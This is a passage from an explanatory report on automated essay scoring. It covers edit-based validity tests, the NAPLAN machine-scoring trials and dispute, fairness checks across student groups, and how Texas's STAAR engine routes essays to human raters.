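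For example, the invented engine that scored the essay on school hours calculated the content score as 0.7 + 0.013 × words − 0.02 × errors, and the conventions score as 2.4 + 0.005 × words − 0.25 × errors.

| Version of the essay | Words | Errors | Content | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| All errors corrected | 100 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 100 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
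| Evidence replaced by an irrelevant claim of the same length | 100 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Whole text written out twice | 200 | 14 | 3 | 0 |

Correcting the errors has the right effect, raising the conventions score by two points and leaving the content score unchanged. The content score responds wrongly to the last two edits. It does not fall when the pupil's best evidence is removed, and it rises by a point when the whole essay is repeated. An organisation score based on the same two counts would not change after the shuffling.

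How an edit should change the scores depends on the rubric and the kind of essay. Shuffling paragraphs should lower the organisation score of an argument that builds step by step, but perhaps not that of a list of unrelated reasons. Adding a false fact should lower the content score when pupils write about a text they have just read, but may not in a test that marks persuasion and ignores accuracy. Human raters therefore need to score the edited essays too, without knowing they were edited. Ideally, each rater scores only one trait, to limit halo effects.

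The evaluator then averages the change for each trait $t$ over $n$ essays, separately for the machine and the humans:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_{t,i}^{\text{edited}} - s_{t,i}^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Suppose that added spelling errors lower the human scores by 0.8 points for conventions and 0.1 for content, and the machine's scores by 0.8 and 0.5. The machine's conventions score falls by the right amount, but its content score falls by 0.4 points too much. If the change varies between essays with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average change has a margin of error of about 0.12 with 100 essays and about 0.7 with three. For a general language model, the evaluator should also rescore some unedited essays to see how much the scores vary on their own.

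### Off-topic and nonsense essays

To test whether the scores reflect relevance, an evaluator can submit good essays under the wrong question. Scores for content and adherence to the task should fall sharply, while the conventions score should not change.

Ordinary agreement figures are weak evidence about this, because nearly all the essays in a test set are on topic. TAPO's average QWK, for example, hardly fell when its input left out the question and the trait descriptions. A few badly misscored nonsense essays hardly affect QWK either. If 1,000 essays have the same pattern of scores as Table A, QWK is 0.64. Adding five nonsense essays that the human gives 0 and the machine gives the top score lowers it only to 0.63.

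The best-known nonsense test is the BABEL Generator, a program that Perelman wrote with three undergraduates from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to produce grammatical but meaningless essays. According to Perelman, these essays received high scores from e-rater and from IntelliMetric, another commercial engine. These were overall scores, so they do not show which trait scores the nonsense would have inflated. Few pupils could write such text unaided in an exam, and a human reader would spot it at once, but an engine that scores meaningless text highly cannot be basing its scores on meaning. BABEL dates from 2014 or earlier, and its results do not show how a current language model would score the same text.

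Pupils may try to raise their scores by padding an essay, repeating themselves or inserting memorised passages. Testing companies respond with screening programs that flag suspicious essays for a person to read. Perelman cites studies up to 2014 that found such strategies could still raise scores, even though ETS was developing tools to detect them.

A screen's usefulness depends on the share of off-topic essays it catches and the share of other essays it wrongly flags. Suppose 50 of 10,000 essays are off topic, and a screen catches 80% of them but also flags 2% of the others. It would miss ten off-topic essays and send 239 essays to human readers, 199 of them wrongly flagged. A developer who reports only the share caught leaves out these false flags, which make up most of the readers' workload. Screening also doesn't correct a content score that rises with length in ordinary essays, because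 those essays have nothing unusual to flag. Having a person read every essay is a stronger defence, provided that the human score can override the machine's.

### Comparing the machine's reasons with a rater's

A general language model can explain its scores, and a teacher may trust a score because the explanation is sensible. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compared the explanations of seven models with those of a certified rater, using 30 emails written in Chinese by American college students and scored from 0 to 6. GPT-4o agreed with the two human raters at a QWK of 0.86 and 0.90, about as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.87).

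Another program then turned each explanation into a list of numbers and measured how similar the model's list was to the rater's, with 1 as the maximum.

| Model | Average similarity when the scores matched | When they differed by one point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The models' and the rater's explanations were slightly less alike when their scores matched than when they differed. One interpretation is that the models often gave the same score as the rater for different reasons, since shared reasons should have made the explanations more alike.

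The measure may be flawed, though. Before comparing the explanations, Hua and colleagues removed common words using a standard list that includes "not", so "not well developed" and "well developed" became the same. They also removed all Chinese characters, including any phrases quoted from the emails as evidence. With only 30 emails, the small differences in the table could also be due to chance.

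Editing the essay is a better check on the stated reason, because even a close match would not prove that the reason produced the score. Suppose the essay on school hours gets 2 for organisation, and the model's explanation is that the fact about sleep comes too late. The teacher can move that sentence earlier and ask for a new score. If the score stays at 2 and only the explanation changes, the stated reason probably did not determine the score.

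### The Australian trials

Australia nearly used machines to score ten traits of pupils' writing in a national test, and the dispute that followed was largely about what those scores measured. Pupils in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9 take NAPLAN, the national literacy and numeracy tests. Markers score the writing test on audience, text structure, ideas, vocabulary, cohesion, paragraphing, sentence structure, punctuation, spelling, and either persuasive devices or, in stories, character and setting, then add the ten scores to get the total. In 2017 results took about three months, and machine scoring was expected to cut this to three weeks, according to an ABC News *Fact file* (2017).

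The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority (ACARA), which runs the tests, first tried four commercial engines on one persuasive task. The developers had 1,014 essays with human scores for building their engines and 339 for testing. ACARA's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* (2015) gives these correlations with one human marker:

| Trait | Second human marker | Four engines |
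|---|---|---|
| Audience | 0.83 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Text structure | 0.81 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Ideas | 0.79 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Persuasive devices | 0.74 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Vocabulary | 0.75 | 0.77–0.82 |
| Cohesion | 0.67 | 0.62–0.70 |
| Paragraphing | 0.79 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Sentence structure | 0.78 | 0.72–0.79 |
| Punctuation | 0.77 | 0.64–0.76 |
| Spelling | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 |

All four engines matched the human markers on every trait, except that one engine's confidence interval for punctuation (0.58 to 0.70) lay entirely below the human one (0.71 to 0.81). ACARA nevertheless concluded that there were no statistically significant differences on any trait.

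One of the four engines, the Lexile Writing Analyser, gave each essay a single score for text complexity and converted it into all ten trait scores. If an engine can match human markers on ten traits with one measurement, then such a match is not evidence that an engine measures each trait separately. Perelman also noted that this engine had apparently scored the quality of pupils' ideas without being given the question.

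The pupils' range of ages partly explains the high correlations. Children from Year 3 to Year 9 all wrote on the same task. Average length rose from 118 words in Year 3 to 371 in Year 9, and scores rose too. In such a group, anything that distinguishes eight-year-olds from fourteen-year-olds will correlate with scores on every trait.

A much larger trial followed, with over 11,000 essays on eight persuasive and four narrative tasks. *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, by Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz, reports an evaluation of one engine, CRASE, carried out with the company that supplied it. The engine's QWK was above the figure for human markers, or within 0.10 of it, in 113 of 120 combinations of task and trait. Four of the seven failures came from a single narrative task that the markers also found hard to score. Paragraphing was a weak point on other tasks. On one narrative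 task, agreement on paragraphing was 0.82 between two humans but only 0.64 between the engine and a human.

The engine did well on agreement, but the evidence on what moved its scores was weaker. Lazendic and colleagues edited essays to make 84 new versions, then had both humans and the engine score them. They treated any change of up to four points in the total score as no change.

| Purpose of the edit | Essays | Engine's total moved as intended | Human total moved as intended |
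|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the score | 32 | 7 | 10 |
| Raise the score | 46 | 11 | 10 |
| Leave it unchanged | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The researchers concluded that likely forms of manipulation would not produce undeserved gains. The engine's scores were no easier to inflate than those of the human markers. The engine raised the totals of 11 essays, and a human also raised five of these, but the six that the human did not raise included good short essays with repeated paragraphs.

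The design could not show which trait scores changed. There were about 30 kinds of edit, with only about three essays for each, and the published results cover whole essays only. If removing all the punctuation had cut the punctuation score from 3 to 0, the result would have counted as no change. Some of the edited essays had also been used to train the engine.

The trial also compared the structure of the scores, using principal component analysis, which looks for the smallest number of underlying dimensions that account for a set of scores. One dimension was enough for both the human and the machine scores, and Lazendic and colleagues took this as evidence that the engine's scores were valid. It does suit a test that reports all ten traits as one total. But for ten scores that all correlate equally at $r$, the strength of the main dimension is

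$$\lambda_1 = 1 + 9r$$

and each of the others has a strength of $1 - r$. The usual rule counts only dimensions stronger than 1, so ten such scores will always appear to have a single dimension. Ten copies of one score would pass perfectly.

The correlations between traits are more informative. Across the eight tasks in the second part of the trial, they averaged 0.69 for a human marker and 0.78 for the engine. On one story task, cohesion and punctuation correlated at 0.43 in the human scores and 0.71 in the engine's. Some increase is expected, because a machine doesn't make the random errors that weaken correlations. Lazendic and colleagues attributed the higher correlations to the engine's use of the same features for all ten traits and said they needed monitoring. They matter because schools use the trait scores separately. For example, one official guide shows teachers how to respond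 when their pupils score below the state average for character and setting.

Spelling is the clearest example of a score changing for the wrong reason. Human markers could overlook typing slips, such as "cst" for "cat", but the engine counted them as spelling errors. This difference appeared in versions of the engine trained across several tasks, while those trained for a single task scored spelling consistently.

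### Perelman's critique and the ministers' decision

Perelman recounts in *Reports and media coverage* that the New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union, asked him to respond to ACARA's pilot. In his October 2017 report, he called the study too flawed to justify any use of machine scoring in NAPLAN. He pointed out that the pilot had few test essays, no stories and one task for all ages. He also pointed out that ACARA had wrongly said the 2012 competition showed that every engine agreed with humans better than humans agreed with each other. On the seventh ASAP task, for example, the Lexile engine's QWK with humans was 0.58, while the QWK between humans was 0.72.

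ACARA had already collected the essays for a larger trial, so Perelman was wrong to suggest that it had abandoned its plans for further research. That trial added stories, separate tasks for younger and older pupils, and a broader sample. Perelman's evidence about nonsense essays and faulty grammar checking came from e-rater and IntelliMetric, neither of which ACARA had tested. He said that other companies no longer gave academic researchers access to their engines.

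The larger trial did not meet his demand for independent research, because CRASE's supplier carried out most of the statistical analysis and kept the details of the engine's 26 features confidential. It also left his central objection unresolved, because it did not show that the engine's scores for ideas or audience depended on those qualities in the essay.

In September 2017 the Education Council, made up of Australia's education ministers, agreed in principle that both a computer and a person would score every online essay in 2018. Stanley Rabinowitz, a senior ACARA official and one of the trial's authors, defended the plan as a way to prove that the computer could mark as well as people, according to The Educator's *NAPLAN ‘robot-marking’ plan scrapped*. In December the ministers decided against using machine scoring at all, without saying that the engine had failed a test. Their statement,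 quoted in the NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now* (2018), allowed for a change of policy after further research. ACARA still said the method could be viable but acknowledged that some stakeholders had concerns, iTnews reports in *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans*.

People still marked the writing test in 2026. Victoria's curriculum authority, the VCAA, recruited current and retired teachers for the 2026 marking in its *Notice to Schools 96* (2025), and is seeking markers for about 300,000 essays in 2027, according to its *Writing marker information* page. Machine scoring was meant to remove the delay in writing results, which has shrunk but remains. ACARA (2026) announced in March that schools would get preliminary results for every other subject by the end of April, and for writing from June.

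## Testing for unfairness between groups of students

The engine in the Australian trial counted typing slips as spelling errors, while human markers could overlook them. If pupils without a computer at home make more of these slips, their spelling scores will be lowered more than other pupils', and an average over all pupils will not show the difference. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) describes a fair test as one in which score differences come only from differences in the skills being tested. Under that definition, poor spelling may fairly lower a pupil's conventions score but not their content score.

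### Three questions about a gap between groups

People who ask whether a scorer is fair may have any of these questions in mind:

- Do the groups get different scores on average?
- Does the machine depart from human raters more for one group than for another?
- Do pupils with equal writing skill get different machine scores depending on their group?

A difference in average scores may come from unequal schooling or less time spent learning English, so it does not by itself show that the scorer is unfair. The other two questions are about the scorer, and they can have opposite answers.

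In this invented example, human raters scored the content of essays by 100 pupils learning English and 100 fluent pupils. Machine A avoids the highest and lowest scores but uses no information about who wrote an essay. The last three columns show the average machine score for essays with each human score.

| Human score | Essays by learners | Essays by fluent pupils | Machine A, both groups | Machine B, learners | Machine B, fluent pupils |
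|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The human scores average 1.5 for the learners and 2.5 for the fluent pupils. Machine A's scores average 1.7 and 2.3, so on average it scores the learners 0.2 too high and the fluent pupils 0.2 too low. But a learner and a fluent pupil with the same human score get the same machine score on average. The errors in the group averages arise only because more learners are at the bottom of the scale and more fluent pupils are at the top.

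A developer who saw only the group averages might subtract 0.2 from every learner's score and add 0.2 to every fluent pupil's. This produces Machine B, whose group averages match the human raters' exactly. But it scores fluent pupils 0.4 higher than learners whose essays the raters judged equally good.

| Question | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Do average machine scores differ between the groups? | Yes, by 0.6 | Yes, by 1.0 |
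| Does the machine depart from human raters differently for the two groups? | Yes, by 0.4 | No |
| Do scores differ between groups at the same human score? | No | Yes, by 0.4 |

### The usual tests

The most common test is to calculate the SMD for each group separately. Loukina and colleagues give the limit as 0.10 in either direction and credit it to the 2012 guidelines of Williamson and colleagues, whose limit for all pupils together is 0.15. The standard deviation of all 200 human scores in the example is 0.84, so Machine A's SMDs are 0.24 and −0.24, far outside the limit, while Machine B's are both zero. An evaluator who relied on this test would reject Machine A, even though it treats equally skilled pupils alike, and accept Machine B, which does not.

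Loukina and colleagues therefore recommend looking at three kinds of error. The squared error, $(M-H)^2$, shows whether scores are less accurate for one group, where $M$ is the machine's score and $H$ the human's. The signed error, $M-H$, shows whether they are too high or too low for that group. For a comparison at equal skill, the evaluator fits an equation that allows for the human score:

$$M - H = b_0 + b_1 H + g + e$$

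Here $g$ is the part of the error that varies with the pupil's group, and $e$ is the rest. In the example, $g$ is the same for both groups with Machine A, but 0.4 higher for fluent pupils with Machine B.

Loukina and colleagues showed that the 0.10 limit can flag a scorer that doesn't use group membership. They took human scores from a test of spoken English, taken by speakers of six languages, and simulated machine scores by adding random noise to them. The SMD was −0.13 for German speakers and 0.11 for Japanese speakers, because human raters had given the German speakers mostly high scores and the Japanese speakers mostly low ones. In a sample where every group had the same mix of human scores, all the SMDs were below 0.02.

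A real speech-scoring engine showed the opposite danger. Its SMD for German speakers was 0.08, within the limit. But at equal human scores, it gave German speakers 0.16 points more than Spanish speakers, and Japanese speakers 0.33 points less, on a scale from 1 to 4. The German speakers' advantage was hard to see in the SMD because many of them had high scores, and the engine also pulled high scores down.

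Small groups make all these tests uncertain. The margin of error for a group's SMD is roughly

$$\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pupils in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the machine's errors, measured in standard deviations of the human scores. For an engine with a QWK of 0.75 and the same average and spread as the human scores, $s$ is about 0.7. With 50 pupils, the margin is then about 0.19, so an SMD of zero is compatible with a real gap well beyond the limit. It takes about 200 pupils to bring the margin down to 0.10 and 750 to bring it down to 0.05. A school district may not have 200 pupils with dyslexia who answered the same question.

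Testing many groups also causes false alarms. With seven groups, two traits and eight writing tasks, there are 112 comparisons. About six of them would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the engine treated every group alike.

### What the human scores can hide

All of these tests take the human score as the standard, so they miss any bias that an engine has learned from its raters. For example, if raters mistake unfamiliar grammar for weak thinking and give pupils who write in a regional dialect content scores that are half a point too low, an engine that does the same will still pass every test.

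A machine's scores may also differ from human scores because the machine is less biased than the raters. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, explain that separating bias from real differences in skill would require test questions already known to treat the groups equally. They knew of no public collection of essays that includes such questions.

Random errors by raters cause a different problem for comparisons at equal skill. Some essays with a human score of 2 deserve a 3 but met a severe rater, while others deserve a 1 and met a lenient one. Among pupils from a high-scoring group, more of these essays deserve the 3. A machine that always gave the deserved score would therefore give that group higher scores than another group with the same human scores. If the human scores have a reliability of $r$ within each group and the groups' averages are $\mu_1$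 and $\mu_2$, the expected gap is:

$$(1-r)(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

If the reliability is 0.75 and the groups' averages are 0.4 of a standard deviation apart, a perfect machine would show a gap of 0.10 of a standard deviation.

### Evidence on trained engines

ETS researchers Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali reported an early example of a large group difference in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2012). They compared e-rater's scores with human scores by gender, ethnicity and country. The averages were almost identical for most groups, but e-rater gave essays from mainland China much higher scores than human raters did. It did not do this for essays from Taiwan, although the two places share a language, so the writers' first language cannot be the whole explanation.

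A later study by Ramineni and Williamson, which Barkaoui and Woodworth summarise, suggests a possible reason. Compared with human raters, e-rater penalised language errors less, gave too much weight to organisation and development, and sometimes gave too little to content. That weighting would favour writers who had practised a standard essay structure but had little to say. ETS limited the effect on its test for graduate applicants by using e-rater to check the human score instead of averaging the two.

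Kwako and Ormerod provide more direct evidence about schools. They trained XLNet, a language model that can take in longer texts than BERT, to give overall scores to persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. They tested it on 10,356 essays across 15 writing tasks. Its QWK was 0.86, and its average score almost matched the human average. The researchers weighted the essays so that the groups they compared had the same mix of human scores.

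| Groups compared | Gap in machine scores, in standard deviations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Black and White pupils | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Pupils from poorer and richer families | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| English learners and other pupils | −0.10 | 0.04 |

A negative figure means the first group got lower scores. Only the gaps for girls and for Black pupils were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The gap for English learners was larger than either, but much less certain. On a task about driverless cars, it was −0.37 with a standard error of 0.33, which is compatible with anything from a severe penalty to a moderate advantage.

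Human raters also gave girls higher scores on average than boys, and White pupils higher scores than Black pupils. Kwako and Ormerod conclude that XLNet slightly magnified these differences. Random errors in the human scores would push the results in the same direction. Two raters agreed at a QWK of 0.745, so their combined score would have a reliability of about 0.85. If two groups' averages were 0.4 of a standard deviation apart, rater error alone would produce a gap of 0.06 of a standard deviation. The results are therefore a reason for caution about XLNet, but only weak evidence that it is biased.

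*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) applied the three tests of Loukina and colleagues to essays by adults taking a French certification exam and found no overall bias by gender or by the language that test-takers used. But on essays where the human raters agreed weakly, language accounted for up to 20% of the variation in one model's squared errors. The paper calls this bias small and reports none on a separate set of essays.

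### Evidence on general language models

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, covered many more languages. He used Gemma 3, an open model fine-tuned on 480 essays, to give overall scores to 12,100 TOEFL essays by writers with 11 different first languages. Human raters' scores were available only as low, medium or high.

Within each band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a scale from 0 to 5, the gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. The model moved 52% of low-band essays by speakers of the European languages into a higher band, but only 34% of those by speakers of the East Asian languages. The number of training essays by speakers of each language did not explain the gap. Korean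 speakers had written 56 and Spanish speakers 52, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

Gayed leaves open whether the model was biased or had detected real differences within the broad bands. His figures give some support to the second explanation. The groups that the model favoured most are almost exactly those with the largest shares of essays in the high band, which range from 61% for German speakers to 17% for Japanese speakers. German speakers' medium-band essays were therefore probably closer to the top of that band. By a rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped scores, broad bands and rater error together could account for about half of the gap in the medium band. Bias may explain the rest, but finding out how much would require the raters' original scores.

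Gayed also describes a study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), who used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to score 880 essays by speakers of four languages. The model was more lenient than human raters towards all four groups, especially German speakers. Some combinations of language and level had as few as four essays.

A general language model's scores can also change with what the instruction says about a pupil. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on language models in education, describes an experiment in which Warr had ChatGPT 3.5 score identical writing samples attributed to eighth-graders of different races, family incomes and types of school. The scores changed with these descriptions and with the order of the requests in a conversation. The model is old, but a teacher can easily guard against both effects by leaving out personal details and starting a new conversation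 for each essay.

Removing a pupil's name does not remove clues to their group from the writing. Kwako and Ormerod tested whether they could predict pupils' groups from the representation that XLNet used for scoring. The predictions were poor in nearly all cases, with a kappa of 0.4 or less, but kappa reached 0.75 for identifying English learners on a task about distance learning. This shows that the representation contained information about whether a pupil was an English learner, but not that this information affected the scores. Corsi and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2025) as part of the evidence that biases are strongest when a model correctly infers a writer's background.

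### Grammar scores and content scores

Most of these studies examined only overall scores, so they cannot show whether a group is scored unfairly on one trait but fairly on another. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) separates ideas from conventions and reports average standardized mean differences (SMDs) no larger than 0.04 for any student group on either trait, against a limit of 0.15. These SMDs compare machine scores with human scores for each group as a whole, and do not compare students of equal skill.

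Other school datasets have either trait scores or the groups needed for comparison, but not both. Llama's grammar scores on ELLIPSE were about a full point too low, but all the writers were learning English, so those essays can't show whether its scores would be as far off for fluent pupils. The essays that Kwako and Ormerod used come from both English learners and fluent pupils but have only overall scores. None of these studies gives trait results for dialect speakers or pupils with dyslexia, so they provide no evidence that trait scores are fair to those groups.

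Content scores are especially worth checking. Corsi and colleagues found that machine marks for university assignments rewarded linguistic features more strongly than human marks did. If content scores do the same, they will penalise second-language writers and pupils with dyslexia again for weaknesses that already lower their conventions scores.

An evaluator can check whether spelling errors lower the content scores of pupils with dyslexia by correcting only the spelling in their essays and having the machine score both versions. If the content score rises along with the conventions score, the spelling errors were lowering both.

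To test for bias against dialect speakers, the evaluator can rewrite an essay's dialect grammar in standard English without changing the ideas, then compare the machine's scores for the two versions. Whether dialect grammar should lower a conventions score depends on the rubric, but it should not lower a content score. Because both versions contain the same ideas, the test does not need an unbiased reference score. It can also reveal a bias that the raters and the machine share if a different group of human raters scores each version without knowing about the edits.

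### Reducing bias and what it costs

Loukina and colleagues tried two changes to their speech-scoring engine. In one, they dropped 43 of the 77 features it measured because these differed too much between language groups, even among speakers with the same human score. In the other, they trained a separate engine for each language group.

| Version | Correlation with human scores | Error linked to language, overall | Error linked to language, at equal human scores |
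|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 features | 0.71 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| 34 features | 0.67 | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Separate engine for each language | 0.72 | Not significant | 13.5% |

The percentages are shares of the variation in signed error. Dropping features halved the differences between speakers of equal skill, but it slightly reduced accuracy and widened the differences in the group averages. The separate engines had the opposite effect, much like the correction that produced Machine B. Loukina and colleagues conclude that a scorer may be unable to pass every fairness test unless it is perfect or the groups have the same mix of human scores. When pupils from different groups compete for the same grade or certificate, equal treatment of equally skilled pupils should take priority.

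Removing information about groups is harder for some traits than for others. Some signs that a pupil is learning English are errors that a grammar score should count, so an engine that ignored them would score grammar badly. A content score depends less on these signs.

When a gap comes from compressed scores, a developer can reduce it without using any information about groups. Multiplying each Machine A score's distance from 2 by 1.67 would change the averages from 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6 to 1, 2 and 3 for both learners and fluent pupils. Stretching scores also makes random errors larger, in this case by two-thirds.

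## Running a scorer in a state test: human checks, errors and rescoring

In a live test, unlike a trial on a fixed set of essays, software may fail for an hour, pupils may hand in eight words or a copied passage, and schools may dispute results. Texas has published trait-level figures for its scoring engine in a live test, and a 2025 fault in Massachusetts shows that routine checks can miss errors.

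Texas adopted machine scoring after it redesigned the STAAR tests in 2023 to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026) reports that the state hired about 15,000 people to score the tests in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, saving about $9.8 million. In *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026), the state education agency defends the engine by arguing that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. More than 3.2 million pupils took the reading tests in spring 2026, so the extra cost would be about $5 or $6 per pupil.

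### Two models for each trait

The Texas Education Agency's technical report on spring 2024 covers 16 short-answer questions and eight essay questions, one for each grade from 3 to 8 and one each for English I and English II. When people score an essay, two raters score each trait and the state adds their scores, so a pupil can get up to 6 for ideas and 4 for conventions. If the raters differ by more than one point on a trait, an expert scores it and the state doubles the expert's score.

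The engine, built by the company Cambium Assessment, imitates this procedure. For each trait, one model predicts the first rater's score and another predicts the second rater's. Each model produces a probability for every possible score, and the engine combines them to find the probability of each total $s$:

$$P(\text{total}=s)=\sum_k P_1(k)\,P_2(s-k)$$

Suppose that for conventions the first model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the second gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A total of 2 has a probability of 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.09, or 0.46. Totals of 1 and 3 have a probability of 0.24 each. The engine gives the essay a 2 because that is the most probable total, although its probabilities imply a 0.54 chance that a pair of raters would give a different total.

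Cambium first trained the engine on essays from a 2022 field test, and this version was ready when testing began on 7 April 2024. Cambium then trained the final version on that spring's essays. The agency says this retraining took place within the test window, but it happened a few days after testing closed. The final version then rescored every response.

Retraining fits the engine to how pupils wrote and how raters scored that year. If raters are more lenient than they were the year before, the retrained engine will also give higher scores for the same quality of work, and a comparison between the two years will show progress that pupils did not make.

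### Essays that get zero by rule

Before any person reads an essay, the software gives zero on both traits to essays that meet one of six conditions. These are essays that:

- are blank;
- contain only a refusal such as "I don't know";
- are mostly in Spanish;
- have fewer than nine words;
- consist mainly of the same text repeated;
- match the reading passage, question or directions in at least 80% of their text.

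In spring 2024 these rules applied to about 10% of the 3.22 million essays. Essays with too few words made up 4.7% of the total and copied essays 3.9%. Nearly 16% of third-graders received a zero under these rules.

Most of these zeros are probably right, since few eight-word essays deserve a point. The copying rule is riskier, because a rater might give a point to a young pupil who copies long passages as evidence and adds a sentence or two of explanation.

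The published figures include no check on the roughly 320,000 essays that the rules automatically scored zero. The state sends about 10% of essays to human raters at random, but only after removing these zeros, so the agreement figures exclude them. The sample's size confirms that the zeros were removed first, because it is 9.0% of all essays and almost exactly 10% of the remaining ones.

The Texas Education Agency, however, said in its 2023 public account of the scoring process that essays with these codes go to human scorers. It said the same in *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), a letter to school districts that specifically mentions short and copied responses. Procedures may have changed between December and spring, but anyone who relied on these explanations would have thought that a person had read every such essay.

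### Which essays a person scores

Human raters scored 28.2% of the 9.69 million responses, including short answers, in spring 2024. For essays alone, the share was 29.2%, ranging from 23.6% in English II to 37.5% in grade 5. Raters did not see the engine's score, and their score became the final one.

| What happened to the essay | Share of essays |
|---|---|
| Automatic zero | 10.0% |
| Human score, random sample | 9.0% |
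| Human score, unusual response | 3.7% |
| Human score, low confidence | 16.5% |
| Engine's score only | 60.8% |

The random sample lets the agency measure how well the engine scores ordinary essays. Human scoring of the other two groups is meant to protect individual pupils.

An essay counts as unusual if many of its words did not appear in the training essays, if it is very short but scored above the minimum, or if the two models' scores differed by more than one point. Experts read these essays and, depending on the grade, gave zero for ideas to 97% to 100% of those with unfamiliar words. The agency has considered no longer sending those essays to people. However, about 3% of the 1,868 such essays by third-graders earned at least a point for ideas, so an automatic zero would have been wrong for more than 50 children.

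A statistical model estimates, for each trait, how likely the engine's score is to match the final human score. The software puts the two estimates on a common scale, adds them, and flags an essay as low-confidence if the total falls below a threshold set to catch the lowest tenth. The share sent to humans was higher than a tenth because an essay went to a human if either the original or the retrained version of the engine flagged it. Because the estimates are added, a high estimate for ideas can offset a low one for conventions, and the conventions score may then go unchecked.

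### Agreement on each trait

The table compares the engine's scores with the final human scores. "Large errors" are differences of two points or more, on scales of 0 to 6 for ideas and 0 to 4 for conventions.

| Test | Ideas: QWK | Ideas: exact | Ideas: large errors | Conventions: QWK | Conventions: exact | Conventions: large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 0.87 | 58.9% | 7.2% | 0.83 | 57.3% | 7.5% |
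| Grade 4 | 0.87 | 49.3% | 10.6% | 0.82 | 54.4% | 8.7% |
| Grade 5 | 0.86 | 53.7% | 11.6% | 0.83 | 60.4% | 9.6% |
| Grade 6 | 0.88 | 52.4% | 12.9% | 0.81 | 56.1% | 11.5% |
| Grade 7 | 0.90 | 53.8% | 8.2% | 0.83 | 55.7% | 8.8% |
| Grade 8 | 0.90 | 53.7% | 7.9% | 0.86 | 59.1% | 7.0% |
| English I | 0.92 | 59.0% | 7.0% | 0.88 | 61.1% | 7.0% |
| English II | 0.87 | 49.8% | 12.2% | 0.82 | 58.8% | 11.5% |

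Every QWK is well above the usual minimum of 0.70, yet the engine gave the same score as the raters on only 49% to 61% of essays. Most of its errors were one point.

The agency does not report how well two pairs of raters would agree on these totals, but its other figures allow an estimate. Individual raters agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.73 to 0.84 for ideas and 0.67 to 0.78 for conventions. If single raters correlate at $r$, the totals from two separate pairs should correlate at

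$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

That gives 0.84 to 0.91 for ideas and 0.80 to 0.88 for conventions, almost the same as the engine's figures. On average, the engine agreed with a pair of trained raters about as well as another pair would have. This is good evidence for the engine, but it also shows how uncertain a single essay's score is, whether the engine or a human rater gives it.

Agreement was much lower on low-confidence essays.

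| Test | Ideas: QWK | Conventions: QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Grade 4 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Grade 5 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Grade 6 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Grade 7 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Grade 8 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| English I | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| English II | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The engine's conventions score in English II was off by two points or more on 30% of the low-confidence essays. Human raters also found these essays hard to score. Their QWK with each other was 0.27 lower on average than in the random sample, and only 0.32 for conventions in English II. Part of the drop comes from the narrower range of scores among these essays. Human scores for low-confidence essays are therefore only somewhat less doubtful than the engine's.

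Sending low-confidence essays to human raters catches only a minority of the large errors. By a rough calculation from the agency's figures, about a fifth of the essays that the engine could score were low-confidence, and they contained nearly two-fifths of the large errors on each trait. Of the 1.96 million essays with only an engine's score, about 8%, or 150,000, would have an ideas score at least two points away from the score raters would have given. A second pair of raters would also have differed by that much on many essays, but their disagreement would have been visible.

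### Weak points in the evidence

Across the eight questions, Cambium used 50,209 of the 287,827 essays in the random sample, or 17%, to retrain the engine and check the retraining. An engine usually does better on essays it has learned from, so the figures may be slightly too high.

Cambium also tested the engine on 7,485 essays held out of training. The engine did slightly better still on these, averaging a QWK of 0.90 for ideas and 0.85 for conventions, probably because they were easier to score. The agency states in a footnote that the retraining data consisted mainly of responses on which the human raters agreed.

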